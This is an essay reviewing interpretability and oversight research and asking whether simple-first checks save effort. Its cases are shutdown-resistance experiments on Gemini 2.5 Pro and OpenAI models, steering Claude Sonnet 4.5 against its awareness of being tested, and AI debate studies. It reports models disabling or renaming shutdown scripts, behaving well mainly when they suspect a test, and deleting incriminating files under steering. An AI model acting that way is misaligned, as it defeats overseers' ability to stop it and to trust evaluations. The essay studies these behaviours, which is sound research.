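A team that had given up on reading internals because search worked so well would have stopped too early and missed that last result. The evidence for the result has weaknesses, though. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, and versions trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also amended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules had undervalued.

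### From months to hours

The four questions give different answers for the two cases.

| Question | Describing activations | Hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|
| Was the simple check available at the start? | Yes, it needs the text and an ordinary copy of the model | Yes, for anyone with the training data |
| Did the original team run it? | Li and colleagues published it later, on tasks from earlier papers | Yes, after the blind part but in the same paper |
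| Did anyone change course? | Yes, towards harder tests and better training data | Yes, a later audit tested agents without training data |
| What record of effort exists? | Processor time for some systems | Nothing that isolates the time search would have saved |

In both cases the change of course led to more work. Nobody is known to have abandoned describers because of Li and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues published a bigger version of the same approach with eleven authors. The better tests improved the quality of research but did not save effort.

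The time a check took to arrive is a poor measure of the waste, because in these cases it depends more on the chosen starting date than on anything the researchers did. Li and colleagues' paper appeared in September 2025, 18 months after SelfIE and nine months after LIT. For the audit, the delay was zero counted from the paper's publication in March 2025, or 17 months counted from October 2023, when the wave of interest in SAEs began.

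Even an agreed interval is a poor measure of hours worked. Two people working half-time for 18 months put in 18 person-months, and twelve people who all join for the last three months put in 36. Some of that work, such as writing the software for inserting activations, would have been needed anyway.

Processor time is the only measure of effort these papers report. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 of them, or 576 processor-hours, for the main training stage on Gemma 3 27B. A text-only control needs no training, so running it first could have saved a team those hours. For the smaller oracle, that is less than a day of machine time, and the papers don't report the staff time spent designing it.

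## Two investigations that began with the simple method

In two investigations from 2025, researchers tried a simple method early and got a usable answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team carried out one of them and cites both as arguments for the simple-first norm. Of the cases so far, these two most resemble what we would expect to see if starting with the simple method saved effort.

### Why a model resisted shutdown

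Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, had reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. In its experiment, a model at the command line of a simulated computer solves a series of easy maths problems, running a small program to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. The shutdown depends on a script that the model can edit or disable. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the script, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with the shutdown less often.

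This looks like self-preservation. To test this, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) rebuilt the task from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. This was much stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. The model complied in 7% of runs. In other runs, it tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the scripts.

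When the team told the model in advance that it might be shut down and must comply, compliance rose to 84%. In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

The team then read the reasoning the model had written before acting. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the maths task, or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. If so, either ranking the instructions or removing the conflict should end the resistance. The team tested both predictions.

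| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team ran each version 1,000 times. It also tried the last three on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and both complied in all 500 runs.

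The prompt in the third row also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which the strict measure counted as a failure. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply. This doesn't affect the last row, which keeps the original instructions and only moves the shutdown.

A perfect score also does not rule out rare failures. If a model resists in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A thousand runs without resistance are therefore compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, and 500 with about 0.6%. The team expected that a large enough sample might turn up some resistance.

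### Where the team stopped

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team describes reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, and adds, "We then stopped because it worked." The team had kept testing its explanation after the first perfect score, as the last two rows of the table show, but it never moved on to methods that examine activations, which it considered expensive to apply to a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro.

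The simple check was available at the start, and the team ran it first and used the result to decide what to do next. The only thing missing is a record of the effort involved. Google DeepMind calls the work a "brief investigation" but doesn't say how many days it took. Nobody applied the more laborious methods to the same question, so how much effort they would have taken and what they would have found are unknown.

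The nearest thing to a time record is BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, which describes a replication that one participant in a project sprint completed in a week while also working a job. In that replication, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, and never with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. But the participant had Palisade's code and already knew what to test, whereas DeepMind's team had to build its own version of the task and come up with the explanation.

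### Did the simple method settle the question?

While the DeepMind team was preparing its write-up, Palisade published a follow-up in which clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it. The team tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment, where they worked less well than the team's prompts.

Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even when given DeepMind's instruction. The DeepMind team speculates that such models may tend to treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't investigate because it had no access to the models' internals. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar result from a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

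None of this undermines the explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does count against the broader idea that clear instructions always solve the problem, which Google DeepMind was careful not to claim. In the original write-up, the team allowed for a mild preference for self-preservation and concluded that this environment was too noisy to measure one. In a later essay, the team said more bluntly that Gemini "was simply confused". Someone who read only the essay could easily think that the investigation had settled more than it did.

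Some readers thought the investigation had answered the wrong question. One commenter on the original post argued that almost any goal gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, the model's goal of finishing its maths problems was an example of the danger, not an innocent alternative to it. A prompt can forbid one such behaviour, but the same reasoning could return in a situation the prompt doesn't cover. A member of the DeepMind team replied that this was a reasonable general expectation, but that the experiment added no evidence of a drive that persists across tasks. He was also less worried about goals that come from a prompt, because a prompt can override them.

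Another commenter doubted that the advance warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it, would not hide the pen. The team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This explains the behaviour well, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would act if it believed the shutdown was real.

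Palisade Research is still working on the larger question. Its December 2025 funding appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, says that behavioural experiments mostly show what a model can do under certain conditions and reveal much less about why. Palisade plans to vary prompts and environments systematically and to use activation steering on models whose internals outsiders can access. If this work finds a general drive that reading and prompting missed, the DeepMind team will have explained what Gemini did in this task but stopped too early to learn about such drives.

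### Steering with two sentences

The second investigation was part of Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In one test, the model faced 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something seriously wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion.

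Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers tried to suppress the suspicion by steering. They ran two short prompts through the model, "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They recorded the activations at the last token of each and subtracted the second set from the first, as Marks and Tegmark had done with averages over many sentences. The result, v, is a direction from "real" towards "fictional". During the test, the researchers pushed the model's activations h the opposite way at every token:

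h′ = h − c × v

For example, if v is (3, 0) and c is 0.5, activations of (5, 2) in a test scenario become (3.5, 2). If c is too small, the model behaves as before, and if it is too large, the output becomes nonsense. The researchers chose the strength by trial and error.

They made four vectors from pairs of prompts in this way and took ten more from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Steering against any of the fourteen made the model mention testing less often, and steering against some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, while most vectors gave either zero or 1–5%. Ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence that disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction was not enough to cause it. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

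The DeepMind team's essay overstates the result when it says that Sonnet 4.5 was revealed to be misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%, since that figure is the highest of fourteen results on one test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases, and on a test about financial crime it led to none. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some vectors directly affected the model's ethics as well as its awareness of being tested. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written deliberation that usually comes before such an act, which could mean that steering had simply impaired its reasoning.

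### Did the simple vector beat the autoencoder?

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Anthropic describes a smaller difference between the methods. It reports the 8–9% as the maximum across all fourteen vectors. In another experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the steered model, and two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the fictional and real prompts, and the other was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content.

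Anthropic did not set out to rank the methods, and its experiment did not compare them fairly. The researchers scaled all the SAE vectors to the same length but multiplied the vectors from prompts by a common number, so some of the prompt vectors steered the model more strongly than others. The samples were also small. If one vector led to misbehaviour in 8 scenarios out of 100 and another in 5, chance could easily explain the difference. The results support the more modest claim that subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another produced vectors that worked about as well as those from a trained SAE.

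Even so, the simple vector saved Anthropic little effort, if any. By the time the researchers tried steering, they had already trained the SAE and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several latents for fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most. Anthropic says it focused the investigation on test awareness for this reason and because the model mentioned tests more and more often as training went on. The simple method also helped the researchers use the SAE, because they found some of the later latents by looking for directions similar to the vectors from prompts.

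A lab without an SAE could perhaps have saved more effort by not training one. It could have read transcripts, noticed the remarks about testing, and written a few pairs of prompts. But it would have lacked the independent sign that something had changed inside the model, and that sign would matter more for a model that didn't mention its suspicions.

The method was less informative on Anthropic's next large model. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 with both kinds of vector. The model mentioned testing less often, but its rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. Hua, who worked on similar experiments, guesses that a change in training had made Opus 4.5 less reliant on noticing tests. Steering may also have left unspoken suspicions in place, and Hua suggests steering several layers at once to eliminate the remarks about testing.

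### Why few such successes reach print

Neither original report presents its results as a success for simple methods. DeepMind's write-up is about why models resist shutdown, and it was only in the later essay that the team described its decision to stop before examining activations. Anthropic's report is about Sonnet 4.5. The argument about method came from people recommending the norm, including Nanda, who told an audience that Anthropic had succeeded with "incredibly stupid methods".

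Without such a motive, a researcher who solves a problem in an afternoon has little reason to publish. The method isn't new, and writing a paper could take longer than the work did. Nobody else learns what the researcher would otherwise have built. A complex project that disappoints is more likely to leave a public record, because it has produced code and results, and several people want something to show for their time.

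The shutdown investigation probably overcame this because Palisade's finding was already well known. Major newspapers and broadcasters had covered it, and a member of Congress had cited it in a hearing, so even a mundane explanation was worth publishing. A researcher who found a mundane explanation for an obscure oddity might only have mentioned it to a colleague. BlueDot's replication came out of a programme that gave people a week to complete a small project.

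The DeepMind team says that its confidence in its approach comes from many projects, and that it chose the Sonnet 4.5 case because it was unusually clear. Choosing a clear case is a sensible way to illustrate advice, but it doesn't show how often a quick explanation is correct. To estimate that, readers would also need to know about the projects the team did not choose as examples, including any in which a model's written reasoning suggested a plausible explanation that turned out to be wrong.

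## When an early cheap test points the wrong way

The shutdown and steering investigations ended early because a simple method gave a usable answer. A discouraging early test can also end a project that would have succeeded. These false stops leave even less of a record than quick successes, since nobody does the work that would reveal the mistake. The nearest thing to a public example is research on AI debate, where researchers continued despite discouraging first tests.

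Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, training models to win debates should also train them to tell the truth.

### Two discouraging studies

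Researchers at New York University wanted to train models to write such arguments, and first checked whether arguments written by people would help a judge. Their study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions from QuALITY, a dataset about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen hired writers produced one short argument for the right answer to each question and one for a tempting wrong answer, each with up to three quotations from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

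The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to consult the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The researchers suspected that debate might work only if each side could answer the other, so their second study that October, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. They also chose the better half of a pilot group as judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% when they also saw the first arguments, and 72.2%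 when they saw the counter-arguments too. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### Trying again with the story hidden

Some of the same people were already working on a third attempt, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Its pilots began in autumn 2022, and its co-authors included Samuel Bowman, who also co-authored both earlier studies. This time the judges could not read the story at all and saw only the quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Most of the 19 participants belonged to the university's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and ask for more rounds, for a small score penalty.

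The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage.

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. A software tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. The table shows judges' accuracy in the studies on QuALITY.

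| Study | Debaters | Judges' access to the story | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | None | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | None | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4 Turbo | None | 88% | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) |
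| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4 Turbo | None | 76% | 54% (consultancy), 48% (no help) |

The GPT-4 result in the third row is probably the best example here of a small test that could have misled someone. It rests on 87 debates and 76 consultancies. If we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

−2 ± 1.96 × √(78 × 22 / 87 + 80 × 20 / 76) ≈ −2 ± 12.5

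The true effect could therefore have been anything from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 10.5. That range includes a benefit as large as the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. A team would need about 260 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 84%.

GPT-4 was also bad at both jobs. As a debater it kept repeating itself, and 35% of the material it quoted was redundant, compared with 3% for people. As a consultant it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This made consultancy look safer than it would be with a more skilful model. Michael and colleagues warned that the result might only reflect the limits of current models or of their prompts. Giving up on AI debaters because of it would have proved a mistake within a few months.

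### Why the first studies found nothing

Michael and colleagues point to differences in design as an explanation for the earlier results. In their debates, the judge could ask questions and continue for as long as they wanted, but could not read the story. Small samples are a less likely explanation, because the single-turn dataset contains 2,944 arguments, enough for almost 1,500 questions, and three workers judged each question.

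Later experiments provide little support for the first two explanations. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. The remaining difference, whether judges could consult the story, is therefore the most likely explanation, although the later debaters were also more skilled.

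If so, the early result was correct for the conditions Parrish and her colleagues tested. Judges who can look things up themselves may gain little from hearing two people argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested this more broadly, using nine tasks and judges of varying strength. On some tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. On others, including mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

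Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its results were less impressive compared with letting the judge answer without help. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

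Debate's advantage is smaller against a stronger baseline. On hard questions, judges in the self-play study were right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant, a gap of 9 points. With double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer, they were right 62.0% of the time, which reduces the gap to 3.7 points. On easy questions, the gap between debate and double consultancy was only 0.3 points.

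### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has clarified when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the AI became stronger.

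Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline leaves out the critic and lets the first model argue for its own answer. This is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy because no model has to defend an answer it judges to be false.

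They measured accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution rather than just summarising the arguments.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
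|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two small differences at the bottom are not statistically significant. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking after the critic's input. In the other three, the critic was better and the judge kept checking. This may explain why the gains differed, but the explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. The gain can also depend on the prompt's wording. The third pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

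Either the gpt-oss models or the larger Qwen pair would have been a reasonable choice for a first test of debate on code. A team that tried only the gpt-oss models would have concluded that debate does not work on code, while a team that tried only the larger Qwen pair would have concluded that it does.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For judging answers, they suggest a simpler procedure than debate, in which a model answers, a critic comments once, and the judge decides. Their suggestion came eight years after debate was originally proposed. They did not test whether rebuttals are useful for training.

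### Would stopping in 2022 have been a mistake?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises that if exploration reaches its time limit without producing a concrete task, researchers should extend it at most once. The DeepMind team wrote this for a different kind of project, but the two studies from 2022 resemble a first attempt followed by one extension. A group that strictly applied this limit to debate would have stopped in October 2022, just as the pilots for the first positive result were beginning.

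That is a real drawback, but there are several reasons not to make too much of it. Parrish and her colleagues were mainly testing whether debate worked, not whether a simpler method was enough. They did try a simpler method, showing judges the quotations without the arguments, and that comparison has held up well. When Khan and colleagues did the same with model judges that couldn't see the story, quotations alone led to much higher accuracy than quotations with arguments. They kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. This suggests that the early comparison identified something true about what judges find useful, though it doesn't show that judges can do without debate altogether, because the quotations still came from two opponents trying to win.

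The later teams that got a different answer from the 2022 experiment had changed the debaters, the judges or the judges' access to the story, sometimes all three at once. Their positive results show that debate can help under other conditions. Parrish and her colleagues had said this was possible, describing their single-turn study as limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate.

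Finally, other researchers kept working on the wider problem. In November 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. They called this chat method a trivial baseline. Groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind went on to study debate too. If the New York group had stopped, someone else might well have found the positive result later, in which case stopping would only have delayed the finding.

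The case suggests only that a strict stopping rule would have ended one group's work on debate before its first success. It doesn't show how often this happens, since we know about the case because the group kept going. The value of that success is also unclear, because debate had little or no advantage in several later comparisons.

### A project without a goal

The second example comes from the DeepMind essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a project that Christina Lu led under Jack Lindsey's supervision. The project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chat model plays by default. The researchers tried various things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the first principal component of their data seemed to represent the Assistant.

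The researchers only then had something concrete to test, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of this direction would make it harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team concedes that the project "may not have gone anywhere" if the researchers had tried to define such tasks at the start.

The resulting paper, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), reports that a model's default persona is linked to a single direction in its activations. This direction appears to encode properties of the Assistant and of the kinds of character the Assistant draws on. Users can deliberately push the model away from the Assistant end with prompts, and the model can also drift away during some kinds of ordinary conversation.

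This is a problem for the advice to set time limits and choose a task early, but hardly for the simple-first norm. PCA is one of the simplest methods available, and it produced the key observation. Finding out what to look at took a month or two, and a researcher who followed method minimalism strictly could still need that long.

We also can't tell whether a time limit would have ended the project. Two weeks plus one extension of the same length is four weeks, and the discovery may have come soon after that or much later. But the DeepMind team asks only for signs of life, and the researchers may have had some by then. The account is a brief retrospective summary by another team, and it doesn't say what the researchers knew at each point. It also covers only a project that succeeded, not explorations that went on just as long and found nothing.

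### A prompt to decide or an order to stop?

A defender of the two-week limit could reply that it only requires a team to stop and think. On this view, Lu's team could have reached the deadline, explained why the question still looked promising, and continued. Parrish and her colleagues could have said that their judges had too much access to the story, and then designed another study. The limit would then keep teams from continuing by default without forcing them to abandon anything.

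Parts of the essay support this reading. The DeepMind team says the right period varies with the cost of experiments and the number of people involved. The team considers it most important to set a date in advance and actually check in, ideally with someone outside the project. It calls failure to find a task after genuine effort a bad sign, which leaves room for judgement. But the essay also says the team aims to drop a direction that shows no promising signs after two weeks. Its limit of one extension sounds much more like an order, and a junior researcher could easily read it as one.

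In one project described in the essay, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the DeepMind team, persisted after several methods failed. They wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all of its training data. They changed datasets and eventually succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. But they had a clear task from the beginning, so the limit on open-ended exploration did not apply to them. The account includes no dates or information about whether anyone considered stopping.

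Better evidence would be notes that teams wrote at their check-ins, before they knew how the project would turn out. The notes would need to record what the team had found, whether it continued, and why. If teams treat the check-in as a prompt to reconsider, some projects without promising results should continue for a stated reason, such as a flaw in the first test. If nearly all such projects end at the deadline, teams are treating the limit as an order to stop, regardless of the written advice. Someone would also have to resume a few of the abandoned projects to find out whether stopping them was a mistake.

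## Why the effort saved is so hard to count

A team that rightly drops a weak project and a team that wrongly drops a good one usually leave the same public record, which is nothing. An estimate of the effort saved by early checks has to include both. It also has to include the cost of every check, even when the team then carried on as planned. For one project, the expected net saving is

p·s·W − c − (1 − p)·f·L

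The table defines each symbol and gives it an invented value for a worked example. W, c and L are in weeks of one team's work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the simple method is good enough | 0.3 |
| s | If it is, chance that the check shows this and the team stops | 0.8 |
| W | Average work avoided by stopping | 20 weeks |
| c | Cost of the check | 1 week |
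| f | If the complex method is better, chance that the team drops it because of the check | 0.1 |
| L | Average loss from such a false stop | 40 weeks |

With these values, 24% of projects (0.3 × 0.8) stop for a good reason and save 20 weeks each, an average of 4.8 weeks per project. The check takes one week. False stops happen in 7% of projects (0.7 × 0.1) and lose 40 weeks each, an average of 2.8 weeks per project. The net saving is 4.8 − 1 − 2.8 = 1.0 week per project, and small changes to the inputs can turn it into a loss.

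| Change to the example | Work avoided | Check | False stops | Net saving (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | +1.0 |
| f rises to 0.15 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| p falls to 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | −3.0 |
| W falls to 10 weeks | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −1.4 |

The break-even point for f, the rate of false stops among projects where the complex method is better, is about 0.136, so a team would need to know whether f is 10% or 14%. Nobody appears to have measured it. Calculations that leave out false stops make early checks look better than they are. One example is the calculation that a three-day check has to prevent a 120-day project once in forty attempts to break even.

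### What the known cases say about the inputs

W is easy to overestimate because it covers only the work up to the point where the team would have compared the methods anyway. Suppose a team plans a 30-week project but would have run the simple method in week 20 and stopped there. An early check then saves 20 weeks, not 30. With the other invented values unchanged, the check saves effort overall only if the comparison would otherwise have come after about week 16. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA before they published, so an earlier comparison could have saved them only part of the project. An early check may also replace a later one, in which case it adds less effort than c.

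The cases give one figure for p, but it covers only one family of methods on one kind of task. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, a practitioner would have chosen an ordinary probe over an SAE probe on 99 of 113 tasks. Using p = 0.88 in the example gives a net saving of 12.6 weeks. Even for these methods and this kind of task, the figure may not hold everywhere. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions that Nguyen and colleagues got better results from SAEs when detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

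The evidence on s suggests that a single check often isn't enough. Smith and colleagues wanted several negative results before they cut back on SAEs, and work on CCS continued after the PCA result was published. If s were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the example would give a loss of 2.0 weeks.

Teams can't fix this simply by acting on checks more readily, because s and f probably rise together. A stubborn team might have s = 0.4 and f = 0.05, and would save exactly zero weeks on balance. A hasty team with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 would stop nearly every project it should, but would lose 0.9 weeks per project because it would also drop good ones.

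The value of f depends partly on whether a method's early faults are fixable, which is hard to judge in advance. One fault of SAEs is feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept fails to respond to some examples because a more specific latent responds to them instead. According to Smith and colleagues, a fairly small change to SAE training seems to have reduced this fault substantially. A team that had earlier given up on SAEs because of feature absorption might have mistaken a fixable fault for a permanent one.

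L, the loss from a false stop, is hard even to define, because the team loses a result but the formula measures L in weeks. One option is to ask how many weeks of other work the team would give up to have that result, then subtract the weeks it gained by stopping. If another group soon finds the same result, the loss to the field is only a delay.

### Projects that leave no paper

The shutdown investigation is one of the clearest examples of a simple method being enough, but even there W is unknown, because the DeepMind team never tried the methods that examine activations. The team might have spent months on them, or it might have given up after two days, in which case the simple method saved almost no effort.

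The effort saved is also hard to count because someone else might have done the same work. The DeepMind team says in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when a finding goes viral, many people have the same idea for investigating it. Palisade Research's shutdown result was one such finding, and Palisade tested clearer prompts too. If an early check saves one team 20 weeks, another team may still spend 20 weeks on the same question.

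Even someone who read every paper in the field would miss the dropped projects. Suppose 100 teams follow the norm, using the invented values above. Of the 30 projects where a simple method is good enough, 24 stop and 6 carry on. Of the 70 where the complex method is better, 7 stop by mistake and 63 carry on. If every completed project leads to a paper, readers see 69 papers, and the norm has saved 100 weeks in total. If f were 0.2, 14 projects would stop by mistake, readers would see 62 papers, and the norm would have lost 180 weeks. Readers don't know how many teams started, so they can't tell from the number of papers whether the norm saved or lost time.

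Published debunkings give a distorted picture for a related reason. In this example, critics could show for only 6 of the 69 papers that a simple method would have been enough. The 24 projects where the norm worked as intended are not among those papers. If none of the teams had run an early check, critics could have debunked 30 papers. A long list of debunkings is therefore evidence that teams could save effort, but not that they are saving it.

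Garg ran a word-counting baseline on other researchers' probes, and Li and colleagues ran a text-only control on earlier describers, both after the original work had ended. More papers like these could mean that teams have become careless about baselines, but they could equally mean that more critics are checking, perhaps because the norm of trying the simple method first has become popular.

### How hindsight makes a check look cheap

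A simple check that has settled a question looks like the obvious choice afterwards, but the team had to choose it from many possible checks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists five standard methods, including prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer. If each took a week, trying all five would raise c to 5, and the example would give a loss of 1.8 weeks even if s rose to 1. This estimate is pessimistic, because the essay allows only a few days for three of the methods together.

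But some of the most revealing checks, such as the random words that Farquhar and colleagues added to prompts and the text-only control for describers, were not on any such list. Anyone who now estimates how long these checks would have taken at the start will count the hours spent on the check that worked, but not the time a team would have spent on other ideas first.

The lesson of the Sonnet 4.5 case surprised the DeepMind team, which says it would "certainly have predicted" a year earlier that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested. If asked then whether to compare SAEs with a vector from two sentences, the team might reasonably have expected SAEs to do better. The team recalled its prediction afterwards, and the essay cites no record from the time.

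Accounts written afterwards also tend to be tidier than the work they describe. The DeepMind team calls several of the project histories in its essay "stylised". Stylised histories are fine for teaching a method, but estimating c also requires the false starts and discarded checks.

Checks that don't change a team's plan are even easier to miss. In the example with 100 teams, 69 each spend a week on the check and then carry on as planned, which adds up to 69 weeks. People don't write essays about those weeks, and a paper might give the simple method a row in a results table, as Burns and colleagues did with PCA, without mentioning how long it took. A fair count would include that time, along with any value the teams got from knowing that the complex method was necessary.

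Trying a simple method first sometimes leads to more work, and should. In another project from the essay, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They began by measuring, word by word, how much the trained model's predictions differed from the original model's. Large differences were rare and came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its approach.

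That observation led them to build a more elaborate system in which the original model writes the text and the reasoning model only decides when to backtrack. It recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Starting with a simple measurement helped them choose what to build, but it didn't replace a longer project with a shorter one. The formula doesn't count that benefit.

### Experienced teams and useful leftovers

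Even if someone collected project lengths and found that teams that try a simple method first finish in 20 weeks on average, while others take 30, the difference could have nothing to do with trying the simple method. Experienced researchers may work faster in general and also be more likely to try a simple method first. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, with its early access to new models and its research taste, could be an example.

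The difference could also hide a saving. If teams tend to check early when they expect a problem to be hard, they may finish later than others even though the checks helped.

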